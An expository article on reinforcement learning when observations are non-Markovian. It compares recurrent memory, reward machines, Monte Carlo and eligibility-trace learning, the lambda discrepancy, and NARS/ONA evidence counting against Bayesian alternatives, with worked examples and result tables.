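| POPGym memory tasks (18 settings) | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.44 | 0.386 |
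| Robot control with hidden variables (7 settings) | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Games played from images (4 tasks) | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

A table of windows would have to reach back more than 256 steps to do what the frozen LRU did in the first test. But Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at several tasks, including two that required counting. Freezing the memory also leaves fewer weights to train but doesn't reduce the amount of experience needed. Wang and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps to recall one bit and for 60 million steps on each robot task. Compression removes the table's exponential growth, but an agent with only a few thousand steps of experience may still do better with a table of 1,728 entries.

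Higher scores do not always mean better memory. Tao and colleagues found that in several robot tasks with hidden variables, recurrent agents outperformed memoryless agents that could see every variable. Memory cannot explain this advantage, because the memoryless agents already had all the information that memory could have recovered. The number of parallel simulations and the width of the network also changed the results considerably.

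They therefore built a benchmark from tasks in which agents with more information clearly do better when all other settings are equal. It includes Battleship, mazes, robot control from images, and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. They tested an ordinary recurrent agent, a recurrent agent with an extra training signal designed for partial observability, and a transformer, with 30 runs each. All three did better than agents limited to the current observation and worse than agents with more information. Memory networks therefore recover some of the performance lost to partial observability, at least in these tasks. A third maze was too hard for all three agents, and Tao and colleagues left it out. They attribute the difficulty partly to sparse rewards and hard exploration, which better memory would not solve.

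Swapping one kind of memory for another is also risky. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares GRUs, transformers and a structured state-space model in a method that trains two linked networks. Each alternative to the GRU worked reasonably well when used in only one network, but training collapsed when neither network used a GRU.

A learned summary is also not guaranteed to be Markovian enough. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the error bound of Chandak and colleagues is informative only if the probability of the next observation predicted from the summary is off by less than one percentage point. None of these benchmarks measures that error.

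### Training the memory for reward

Many methods train the summary to predict future observations, which can require more information than the task needs. The coffee robot would have to follow every conversation in the office to predict everything it will hear, but to earn its reward it only needs to know whether an order is open. Kar and colleagues therefore train the summary for reward alone.

Their agent has a small set of internal labels, called agent states. At each step it chooses a new label mₜ with probability ν(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and then an action with probability φ(aₜ | mₜ). Neural networks compute both probabilities. The method treats a change of memory much like an action: it makes the change more likely if high rewards follow. For an episode of H steps, the direction in which the agent should adjust its parameters θ is

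∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ( ∇ log ν(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + ∇ log φ(aₜ | mₜ) ) ]

where J is the expected total reward, the sum runs over all H steps, and Gₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the episode.

The formula does not need the Markov property. The probability of a complete episode is the product of the agent's choice probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's part of the sum does not contain θ, so it disappears from the gradient, however far back the environment's dependence on history goes. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes without a model of the environment.

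Kar and colleagues prove that when rewards and gradients are bounded, the average squared size of the gradient over K episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The agent approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may be a poor one. In the two-state problem, this can happen if both starting states are equally likely and the agent has two labels, switches between them at random, and tosses a coin for each action. Improving the rule for switching labels gains nothing while the actions ignore the labels, and slightly changing the action probabilities gains nothing while the labels carry no information. The gradient and the expected return are both zero, although two labels are enough for a return of at least 8. An agent with random starting weights is unlikely to begin exactly there, but the theorem does not rule out ending at such a point.

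After a million steps, averaged over 10 runs, agents with only 3 to 8 internal labels did better on all five test tasks than two methods that train a summary to predict. The tasks included a maze with 11 positions but only 7 distinct observations, a machine with hidden wear, a patient with hidden drug toxicity and resistance, and a pole on a cart with hidden position and angle. Kar and colleagues did not compare these agents with recurrent agents like those above, so the experiments do not show that discrete labels are the best form of memory. The researchers acknowledge that gradient estimates of this kind vary a lot between episodes, and the learning curves in the navigation tasks fluctuated as a result.

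### A reward machine for coffee

If only the reward depends on the past, the agent can use a more transparent kind of memory called a reward machine. This is a finite automaton, which has a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. It reads the environment's state at each step and gives a reward on some of its moves. Two automaton states are enough for the coffee robot. If a request and a delivery never happen in the same step, the environment has three states: "request", "delivery" and "neither".

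| Automaton state | The machine reads | Next automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no open order | request | open order | 0 |
| no open order | delivery or neither | no open order | 0 |
| open order | delivery | no open order | 1 |
| open order | request or neither | open order | 0 |

The machine's state now determines whether the delivery at 2:10 earns a reward on each of the three afternoons from the first section. On the first, the request at 2:00 moves the machine to "open order", and the delivery at 2:10 earns a reward of 1. On the second, the machine is still in "no open order" at 2:10, so the delivery earns nothing. On the third, the delivery at 2:05 earns the reward and closes the order, so the one at 2:10 earns nothing.

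The repaired state is the pair (s, q) of environment state and automaton state, which has 3 × 2 = 6 possible values. The reward is a fixed function of the current pair and the next environment state s′, so the reward condition holds. The state condition also holds, because the environment was already Markovian and the machine's next state is determined by q and s′. The robot doesn't need to observe q, because it can start the machine in "no open order" and update it from what it sees.

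The second reply to the objection is that the automaton has two states however long the user waits, because it keeps only the one fact that matters. A window has to cover the whole time between request and delivery, so waiting twice as long requires a window twice as long. Regular decision processes extend the idea from rewards to the environment's transitions, which may also depend on the past through a finite automaton.

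Some rewards require more memory than any finite automaton has. If several users can order at once and each should get a cup, the machine needs an extra state for each additional open order. If the number of open orders has no limit, no finite machine is large enough. For most practical tasks a limit is easy to find, but the designer has to choose it.

### Learning the automaton from experience

Someone also has to supply the machine, unless the agent can learn it. Gaon and Brafman let the agent do so while it learns to act. Their agents use either Q-learning or R-max, a method that builds a model of the environment by counting transitions. R-max assumes the highest possible reward for anything it has not yet tried often enough, and so it seeks out the unknown. Both versions follow the same loop:

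1. The agent acts for a number of episodes and stores every sequence of states and actions, marked by whether it ended in a reward.
2. An automaton learner searches for a machine that accepts the rewarded sequences and rejects the others.
3. The agent pairs each environment state with a state of this machine, replays its stored sequences to fill the larger table, and carries on.

They tried two automaton learners. EDSM starts from a tree of all stored sequences and merges branches whose continuations do not contradict each other. In the coffee task it could merge "nothing has happened yet" with "request, delivery, pause", because a delivery earns nothing after either. The second learner, L\*, queries whether a particular sequence would earn a reward, and the agent tries to produce that sequence in the environment to find out. When L\* proposes a complete automaton, the agent looks for a sequence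 whose reward the automaton predicts incorrectly.

For the L\* versions, Gaon and Brafman prove convergence to an optimal policy with probability 1. The proof requires that the reward be a deterministic function of the history that a finite automaton can compute, that the underlying method converge, and that the agent keep trying every action with some minimum probability. It also assumes that the agent can try as often as necessary to produce a requested sequence. In the experiments, the agent gave up after a fixed number of attempts and recorded the sequence as unrewarded, which can give L\* false information.

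The first experiments used a row of slot machines that pay only for certain patterns, such as pulling arm 1 four times and then arm 3. Plain Q-learning and R-max ended up pulling a single arm repeatedly and earned nothing. L\* did well because the agent can produce any sequence of pulls. EDSM was less reliable and often produced automata that were too large or wrong.

The order reversed in one task in a grid world where a robot cleans stains and collects fruit, and its moves succeed only 60 percent of the time. In that task, picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned all the stains. R-max with EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with about 2 million when the agents received the correct automaton in advance. L\* made no significant progress, because the robot could rarely produce the sequences L\* needed. When the reward instead required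 two moves to the right just before picking a fruit, L\* found the best policy and EDSM did not. With two such rewards at once, none of the learners found the best policy.

Exploration was a large part of the problem. Ordinary methods try every action in every state, but an agent learning an automaton must also try different orders of events. Once it finds a rewarded sequence, it tends to repeat that sequence and stops producing informative failures. Gaon and Brafman also had to shorten the stored sequences and cap the number of unrewarded ones to keep the automata small. Their method shows that an agent can discover the missing variable by itself, but it needed millions of steps on a 5 × 5 grid.

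### Learning the environment only once

Even with the right automaton, the pair (s, q) invites wasted effort. A method that treats each pair as a separate state has to learn how the robot moves through the office twice, once with an open order and once without, although the order has no effect on the floor. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoid this with QR-MAX, a version of R-max that splits the transition probability into two factors:

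P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | s′, q)

QR-MAX counts environment transitions for each pair (s, a), regardless of the automaton state, and automaton transitions for each pair (q, s′). In the experiments, it marked an (s, a) pair as known after 39 visits and a (q, s′) pair after only one, because the automaton is deterministic. On a grid with 225 cells, 4 actions and 8 automaton states, this requires at most 225 × 4 × 39 + 225 × 8 = 36,900 counted visits. R-max on the combined states requires up to 225 × 8 × 4 × 39 = 280,800.

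Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-MAX follows a policy more than ε worse than the best one for only a limited number of steps. This limit grows polynomially with the size of the problem and depends on the sum above rather than the larger product. But the thresholds in the proof are too high to be practical. For the same grid, with rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, they exceed 13 million visits per pair, compared with 39 in the experiments. The guarantee therefore explains why the method should scale better, but the evidence for its speed comes from the experiments.

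The tasks below use the largest of three office maps in the main comparison, which has 15 × 15 cells. The figures show the average number of training steps until the agent's policy matched the optimal one in a statistical test. All methods received the automaton state as part of their input.

| Task | Q-learning | R-max | QR-MAX | QR-MAX with known reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 501,559 | 201,731 | 98,663 | 33,815 |
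| Deliver coffee and mail in any order | 1,105,417 | 388,562 | 110,808 | 21,856 |
| Visit four places in order, then deliver coffee and mail | 5,471,046 | 1,581,301 | 159,597 | 14,717 |

The saving over R-max grows from a factor of 2 for the simplest task to almost 10 for the most complex, as expected if R-max relearns the map for each automaton state. Trapasso and colleagues describe QR-MAX as one to two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than its competitors, but their published averages support a factor of 1.6 to 11 over R-max. The larger savings come from the variant in the last column, which is given the rules of the reward machine and can apply each experience to every automaton state at once.

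QR-MAX can learn how the automaton moves between states, but only because the agent sees the automaton's current state at every step. It therefore does not solve the problem that Gaon and Brafman faced. Trapasso and colleagues treat the case where the agent cannot see this state as outside the scope of their work. To use QR-MAX on the coffee robot, someone must already have built the indicator that shows whether an order is open.

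## The second view: learn from whole outcomes

Windows, belief states and reward machines all give the agent more information about its situation, but some of Q-learning's failures can be fixed without more information. In the problem with two doors, the best policy needs no memory, but Q-learning fails to find it because it bootstraps. On the second view, bootstrapping causes much of the damage, so an agent can keep its imperfect observations if it learns from the rewards that actually followed its actions.

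### One path, two updates

*An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) uses a path with three observations. Half of all episodes start at A and half at B. At A the agent can stop, which ends the episode, or go on to C. At B it can only go on to C. At C it has one action, which ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the episode began at A and 0 if it began at B. The agent at C cannot tell where it came from.

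Suppose stopping at A gives a reward of 0.6 and γ is 0.9. Going on from A always gives a reward of 1 one step later, so going on is worth 0.9, and the best policy is to go on.

Suppose the agent goes on in 90 percent of the episodes that start at A. About 47 percent of its arrivals at C then come from A, and the entry for C settles near 0.47. When the agent next moves from A to C, the two kinds of update treat the step differently:

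- One-step Q-learning finds no reward on the way to C and looks up C in the table. The target for "go on" is 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.43. The reward of 1 arrives a step later and changes only the entry for C.
- A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and computes the return from the rewards themselves, which is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The Monte Carlo update has the same form as before, with the return Gₜ in place of the bootstrapped target:

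Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ Gₜ − Q(s, a) ]

The entry for "go on" approaches 0.9 for the agent that learns from whole outcomes, and it keeps going on. ONA's counting of evidence for its rules resembles this averaging. The one-step agent's entry approaches 0.43, below 0.6, so that agent begins stopping at A. The error then grows, because once the agent stops in 90 percent of the episodes from A, only 9 percent of its arrivals at C come from A, and the estimated value of going on falls to 0.08.

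Monte Carlo learning does not remove the aliasing. Its entry for C still averages over both routes, but that average isn't used to update any other entry, and the agent has no choice to make at C.

### The trace parameter as a dial

Eligibility traces lie between the two methods. With trace parameter λ, the target is a weighted average of returns that follow the real rewards for n steps and then bootstrap:

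(1 − λ) [ G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + … ]

Here G⁽ⁿ⁾ is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the discounted table value of the situation that follows. If the episode ends sooner, G⁽ⁿ⁾ is the complete return. With λ = 0 only the one-step target remains, and as λ approaches 1 the average approaches the Monte Carlo return. Q-learning doesn't exactly match the Monte Carlo return at λ = 1, because its updates use the highest table entry for the next situation even when the agent explores a different action.

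On the path from A to C, the formula reduces to

Q(A, go on) = γ [ λ × 1 + (1 − λ) Q(C) ]

| λ | Value of going on, if the agent usually goes on | Value of going on, if it usually stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

"Usually" again means 90 percent of the time, and stopping is worth 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the agent keeps the habit it starts with, because each habit produces estimates that support it. With λ = 0.8, the estimates favour going on, whichever habit the agent starts with.

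### What Pendrith and McGarity proved

Pendrith and McGarity's theorem concerns processes that become Markovian once the agent's full history of observations and actions is added to the current observation. A policy is a *learning equilibrium* for a given method if the values the method would estimate on average under that policy give the agent no reason to change it. They show that the optimal memoryless policies are learning equilibria if the agent learns from complete, undiscounted returns (γ = 1), counted from its first visit to each observation in an episode.

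The proof compares a policy π with a policy π′ that differs from it at a single observation s. Let J be the expected total reward of a policy, P(s) the probability of reaching s during an episode, and V(s) and V′(s) the average returns after the first visit to s under π and π′. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = P(s) [ V′(s) − V(s) ]

The two policies behave identically until they reach s, so any difference in their returns must arise from then on. If another action at s led to higher returns, π′ would earn more than π overall, and π could not have been optimal. The argument holds whatever hidden states underlie s.

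The theorem needs some care when an observation recurs within an episode. The equation compares policies that differ at every visit to s, whereas an exploring agent often tries another action once and then reverts to its usual one. Suppose an agent chooses twice under the same observation and earns 1 for "left, left", 5 for "right, left" and nothing otherwise. "Always left" is the best deterministic memoryless policy. An agent that follows it but tries "right" on the first move earns 5, so "right" appears better, even though "always right" earns nothing. The theorem's conclusion holds here only if the agent keeps to one action per observation for a whole episode. Observations recur constantly in Pong, though they never do in Pendrith and McGarity's examples.

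Even where it holds, the result shows only that learning does not push the agent away from an optimal policy, not that the agent will find one. In another of their examples, the agent makes two choices in a row and has forgotten the first when it makes the second.

| | Second choice 0 | Second choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First choice 1 | 0 | 2 |

Choosing 1 twice earns 2 and is an equilibrium. Choosing 0 twice earns only 1, but it is also an equilibrium, because changing only the first choice gives 0 and changing only the second gives −2. A Monte Carlo learner can get stuck at this worse equilibrium. This cannot happen in a Markov decision process, because any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing the action in a single state.

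### Why bootstrapping and discounting remove the guarantee

One-step Q-learning does worse on the same table. Both first choices lead to the same observation without a reward, so their entries become equal and the agent picks them about equally often. Choosing 0 second then earns 0.5 on average, and choosing 1 second earns 0. Even an agent that starts with the best policy eventually leaves it, and then fluctuates between earning 1 and 0. This settled a conjecture by Singh and colleagues that Q-learning might not find the best deterministic memoryless policy.

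Bootstrapping after n steps instead of one does not restore the guarantee, because adding n − 1 steps between the two choices recreates the problem. Using a λ below 1 does not restore it either, because on the path from A to C, one can always set the reward for stopping between the estimated value of going on and its true value of 0.9. But the possible loss shrinks as λ rises. With λ = 0.99, the estimate is at least 0.891, so a wrong choice loses at most 0.009 of reward.

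Discounting causes a different problem, which also affects complete returns. Suppose half of all episodes reach an observation D after one step and half after two. Action 0 at D earns 1 after the short route and 1.05 after the long one. Action 1 earns 2 after the short route and nothing after the long one. The average reward at D is 1.025 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, so the agent prefers action 0. Measured from the start of the episode with γ = 0.9, however, action 0 is worth 0.875 and action 1 is worth 0.9. Rewards after the long route are discounted by an extra factor of 0.9, which the average at D leaves out. Weighting returns after the long route by 0.9 relative to those after the short route would correct the ranking in this example.

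### How much the dial can matter

Counterexamples show that a failure is possible but not how large it typically is. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* gives exact figures for one control problem. The agent has to keep an observed quantity near zero while a hidden variable disturbs it, and it is penalized for both deviation and effort. The best memoryless policy incurs a penalty 10.4 percent higher than that of the best possible controller. The learner is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses them to adjust the policy. With one-step bootstrapping, its average update settles on a policy that corrects deviations about fifteen times too strongly and raises the penalty by another 35 percent.

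The hidden variable keeps replacing the deviation that the control removes, so the observed quantity stays away from zero for longer than the critic can explain. Because the critic has no term for the hidden variable, it attributes the persistence to the observation and greatly overestimates how steeply future costs rise with it. Learning from longer stretches of real costs removes most of the error:

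| λ | Cost where the average update comes to rest | Excess over the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Almost all of the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99, so λ = 0.9 is hardly better than λ = 0, even though it seems close to Monte Carlo. The right λ depends on how long the hidden variable's influence lasts. With λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6 percent in the standard problem but 3.9 percent if the hidden variable fades twice as fast.

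Neural-network agents trained for 10 million steps showed the same pattern. Their median cost was 0.318 with λ = 0.9 and 0.234 with λ = 0.99. Agents that received the last 32 observations did about as well, at 0.317 and 0.227. This is evidence against the assumption that an agent will use whatever memory it has. But the experiment covered only one environment and one algorithm, and did not include recurrent networks. Agents in an earlier implementation also did benefit from the extra observations in a shorter training run.

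### The gap as a sign of hidden state

If the description is Markovian, every setting of λ leads to the same values for a fixed policy. A difference between settings therefore reveals that something is missing. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this into a measure:

Λ = ‖ Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂ ‖

The two tables contain the values of one policy under two settings of λ, and the norm combines their differences over all observations and actions. On the path from A to C, the entries for "go on" differ by 0.47 between λ = 0 and λ = 1 if the agent usually goes on. The agent can compute both values from its own experience without knowing the hidden states.

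Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for all policies if each observation comes from only one hidden state. They also prove that if any memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all of them do, so an agent doesn't need a special policy to detect the problem.

Some processes have no discrepancy under any policy even though they hide something important. In the Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in succession and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they do not. Neither colour alone indicates the right choice, so every observation has an expected return of zero whatever λ is. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always breaks this symmetry and makes the discrepancy nonzero. The discrepancy is also zero in Majeed's four-state process, but there Q-learning already finds the correct values, so nothing that matters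 for them goes undetected.

A non-zero discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory but not what it should remember. Allen and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network with two value estimates, one for a low λ and one for a high λ, and penalise the squared difference between them. The network can reduce the penalty by remembering information that makes the estimates agree. In Battleship, a partially observable version of Pac-Man and two versions of a rock-collecting task, this agent learned faster and reached higher scores than an ordinary recurrent agent, averaged over 30 runs. In the larger rock-collecting task, the ordinary agent learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. The theory covers only values that have converged, so part of the discrepancy early in training may reflect unfinished learning.

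This penalty is the extra training signal that Tao and colleagues tested in their benchmark. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tests for hidden information without using values. His method first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then checks whether earlier observations reduce the remaining error. He added increasingly persistent noise to the observations in 16 combinations of task and algorithm. The method's score rose with persistence in 7 of them, mostly simulated walking and running, but fell in 8. In tasks with few observed variables, the first stage already accounted for the pattern the second was meant to find. A low score is therefore weak evidence that observations are Markovian.

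### What whole outcomes cost

The main drawback of Monte Carlo learning is noise. A one-step target contains one random reward and one random transition, while a complete return adds up the randomness of everything that follows. Suppose each of the 20 rewards in an episode varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the average of a single reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 samples, but estimating the average undiscounted return equally well takes 2,000 episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Richard Sutton's experiment with a five-state random walk, in which one-step learning converged faster than Monte Carlo and used less data. That process is Markovian, so bootstrapping did no lasting harm. Under aliasing, an intermediate λ may still work better if experience is scarce, because a small permanent error can do less damage than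 a large random one.

A Monte Carlo agent also can't update until the episode ends, so the method doesn't work for tasks that never end. Traces avoid the wait, but their updates get noisier as λ approaches 1.

No setting of λ helps when good behaviour requires memory, as in the two-state problem and the costly coffee task. In Parity Check, agents trained without memory did no better than choosing at random.

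## The third view: reason from evidence about partial descriptions

Rebuilding the state and learning from whole outcomes both start from the idea of a state, although the second does without recovering it. NARS starts from rules such as "if food is in sight and the agent grabs, it has food", which mention two or three facts and leave out the rest of the situation. The system counts how often each rule has worked and failed, and prefers rules with a good record.

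### States that never recur

Pei Wang and Patrick Hammer make the case for this design in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle problems its designers did not foresee. Wang and Hammer attribute four assumptions to decision theory and reinforcement learning:

1. The task is to pick the best action from a complete list.
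2. The agent's beliefs are probabilities of moving from one state to another.
3. A single function assigns a value to every state.
4. The agent has all the time and memory that the algorithm needs.

They accept these assumptions for many applications but not for a general-purpose system. Such a system often has to assemble an action before considering it. Its goals conflict and change, and its deadlines vary so much that even an efficient algorithm may be too slow. They instead assume *insufficient knowledge and resources*, meaning that the system has finite processing power, must respond in real time, and must cope with problems and events nobody anticipated.

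Only the second assumption involves the Markov property. Wang and Hammer argue that the complete state of a changing environment never repeats exactly, so an agent cannot learn what an action does in a state by trying it there again. But a statement describes only some aspects of the state, so it can come true many times.

Suppose 30 independent yes-or-no facts describe an office, and a robot meets a new combination of them every minute. There are about 1.07 billion combinations, so the robot would need more than 2,000 years to see each of them once. But "someone has asked for coffee" is only one of the 30 facts, and the robot can test a rule about it several times a day. Complete histories, like complete states, are too numerous for an agent to experience each one. Wang and Hammer conclude that an agent should stop relying on states, whereas the usual conclusion is that it needs a more compact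 state.

They also consider POMDPs too idealized, because the Markov property applies only to states and the agent still has to estimate the state from its observations. Hammer distinguishes between knowing that a hidden variable exists without knowing its value and not knowing that it exists. A belief state handles only the first case. The coffee robot can track the probability of an open order only if someone has told it that orders can be open. This is a good objection to belief states but a weaker one against recurrent networks, which don't need a list of hidden states.

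Reinforcement learners also rarely use complete states in practice. The label "ball left" in Pong is as partial a description as any statement in NARS. Wang and Hammer anticipate this point and reply that a model whose classifier merges similar states is already "statement-based", since one label covers different situations. If so, the disagreement is partly about terminology.

A table gives each moment exactly one label, but several statements can be true at once. "Someone has asked for coffee" and "the battery is low" may both be true, and the agent can gather evidence about a coffee rule regardless of the battery level. With a table that includes both facts, the agent has to learn about coffee separately for each battery level. But a partial rule may omit a fact that matters, and then it works in some cases and fails in others. The rule's record shows how often each happens, but not which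 case the agent is in.

### Counting evidence

A system with limited knowledge cannot check its beliefs against the facts, so NARS defines truth as agreement with the evidence collected so far. Take a rule of the form "if A has happened and the operation is executed, B follows", which is called a procedural implication. It gains positive evidence when A happens, the agent executes the operation, and B follows. It gains negative evidence when B does not follow. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the two amounts and w their sum. The truth value of the rule consists of a frequency f and a confidence c:

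f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + 1)

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses crows to explain why one number is not enough. The statement "crows are black" has a frequency of 1 both for someone who has seen only one black crow and for someone who has seen only black crows, 10,000 of them. One white crow would lower the first frequency to 0.5 and the second to 0.9999. Confidence measures this resistance to new evidence.

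The general formula is c = w/(w + k), where k is a positive constant and ONA uses k = 1. After k more units of evidence, the frequency must lie between w⁺/(w + k), if all of them are negative, and (w⁺ + k)/(w + k), if all are positive. The width of this interval is 1 − c. A confidence of 0.9 therefore means that the next k units of evidence can move the frequency by at most 0.1, not that the frequency has a 90 percent chance of being right.

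To rank rules, NARS combines the two numbers into the truth expectation:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

This is the midpoint of the interval. It equals 1/2 when there is no evidence and approaches the frequency as evidence accumulates.

| Record | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 5 in 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.917 |
| 50 in 50 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
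| 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| 45 in 50 | 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.892 |

A rule that worked 50 times out of 50 ranks above one that worked 5 times out of 5, because its record is longer. A rule that worked 9 times out of 10 also ranks above one that worked the only time the agent tried it. This protects the agent from rules that were just lucky at the start.

The ranking also depends on k. With k = 1, a record of 5 in 5 ranks above 45 in 50. With k = 10, the expectations are 0.667 and 0.833, and the order reverses. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and says it has no optimal value.

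### Why Wang does not call them probabilities

Wang and Hammer give three reasons for not treating a frequency as a probability, although both lie between 0 and 1. First, a truth value summarizes the available evidence, which may keep changing without settling on a limit. Second, each statement has its own body of evidence, so the system's beliefs may contradict one another. For example, one set of observations may suggest that coffee follows a request 90 percent of the time, and another that it fails to follow 30 percent of the time. No single probability distribution contains both beliefs. The third reason follows from the first two. Without a consistent distribution, the system cannot revise its beliefs by the rules of probability theory.

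The course notes *Artificial General Intelligence* expand on the first reason by adding that we cannot tell from a frequency alone whether a limit exists, let alone what it is.

Pei Wang questioned the Bayesian account of revision much earlier. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, Wang (1993) distinguishes the explicit condition of a probability, such as E in P(S | E), from the implicit background knowledge behind the whole distribution. Bayes' theorem lets an agent add E to what it knows, but the distribution does not contain the information needed to revise the background knowledge. In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) concludes that one probability per belief is not enough where revision is needed.

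Suppose one source has seen 10 crows, 9 of them black, and another has seen 4 different crows, 3 of them black. We can't tell how much weight each source deserves from the probabilities 0.9 and 0.75 alone. Adding the counts gives 12 black crows in 14, a frequency of 0.857 with a confidence of 0.933.

Wang and Hammer also reject the prior in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI combines reinforcement learning with Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each additional bit in its description. Wang and Hammer object that this approach requires unrealistic resources and treats simplicity as a sign of truth. NARS favors simple hypotheses because they take less effort to process.

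ONA applies this idea to its queue of events. The priority of a newly derived event includes the factor 1/log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of nodes in the expression. The factor is 1/2 for three nodes and 1/4 for fifteen. Complexity does not lower the event's truth value, but it can still affect which beliefs ONA forms, because a low-priority event may drop out of the queue before ONA learns from it.

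### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept that an agent needs two numbers and still deny that it has to leave probability theory to get them. Suppose that a rule succeeds with an unknown but constant chance. The Bayesian describes this uncertainty with a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1, and starts with both of its parameters equal to k/2. After w⁺ successes and w⁻ failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

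(w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

Substituting the definitions of f and c into the truth expectation gives the same expression. After 5 successes in 5 trials, with k = 1, both methods give 5.5/6, or 0.917. The Bayesian also combines two independent sources by adding their counts, as NARS does with the crows.

Wang acknowledges the similarity and shows that his interval matches one from Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which gives each event a lower and an upper probability. Wang argues that NARS differs because it uses only the available evidence and does not refer to a "real probability". This changes the interpretation but not the ranking of rules. If the chance of success is constant, the order of successes and failures is irrelevant, and adding up evidence ignores the order too. The constant k also acts as a prior, so NARS still requires choosing one.

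Judea Pearl, a pioneer of probabilistic reasoning in AI, gives a more general version of the reply in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987). He compares an ordinary coin with one that a dishonest gambler made in a basement. Both have a 50 percent probability of landing heads, but people are less sure of this figure for the gambler's coin. In Pearl's model, that coin is fair with probability 0.8, lands heads 60 percent of the time with probability 0.1, and lands heads 40 percent of the time with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.002. The ordinary coin has almost no variance, because hardly anything one might learn about it would change the estimate. The same model gives both the probability and how firm it is, so it needs no separate measure of confidence.

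Wang objects that second-order probabilities lead to an infinite regress, since a probability of a probability may itself be uncertain. This does not affect Pearl's proposal, in which the possibilities are ordinary facts about the coin. A better objection, based on the premise of insufficient knowledge, is that someone has to list the ways the coin might be loaded, and NARS is meant for situations in which nobody can. For a single rule, however, the beta distribution needs no such list.

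The disagreement matters more when a system has many beliefs. A joint distribution over 30 yes-or-no facts takes more than a billion probabilities to specify, unless the designer assumes that many of the facts are independent. Many researchers treat a consistent distribution as an ideal that real systems should approximate. Wang and Hammer reply that a shortage of time and knowledge changes the problem, so a solution that assumes enough of both is not the right ideal. They compare their approach to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", but say that such ideas have rarely been specific enough to program.

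Counting evidence separately for each rule takes little computation, but it ignores how often the outcome occurs anyway. If food turns up in almost every round whatever the agent does, "grabbing leads to food" gets a high frequency even though grabbing makes no difference.

Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, compares NARS with his own Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which do store such background probabilities. When these are very uncertain, the two systems often give similar results. In one induction example, strength (PLN's counterpart of frequency) times confidence is 0.302 in PLN, while frequency times confidence is 0.301 in NARS. This match depends on Goertzel's choice of k = 0.5. With k = 1, as in ONA, the NARS figure is 0.201. When the background probabilities are well known, individual conclusions usually differ greatly, because PLN relies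 heavily on Bayes' rule. Goertzel also suspects that NARS makes hidden assumptions similar to independence.

### How ONA is built

ONA applies this theory to a stream of events. Hammer and Lofthouse, in *OpenNARS for Applications* (2020), describe a design with these main parts:

- Sensory channels turn signals into events. Each event has a truth value and a time of occurrence.
- A sequencer keeps recent events in a sliding window and combines them into sequences.
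- A queue of fixed size ranks events by priority, and ONA processes the highest-ranked ones first.
- Concept memory stores what the system has learned. For each outcome, it holds a table of the rules that predict that outcome, ranked by truth expectation.
- One inference component handles time and action, and another handles categories and relations.

Hammer left the last component unused in his comparison with Q-learning, so only the parts that deal with time and action matter for those experiments. Later versions of ONA replaced the sliding window with a separate component for temporal inference, which can build rules from derived events as well as observed ones.

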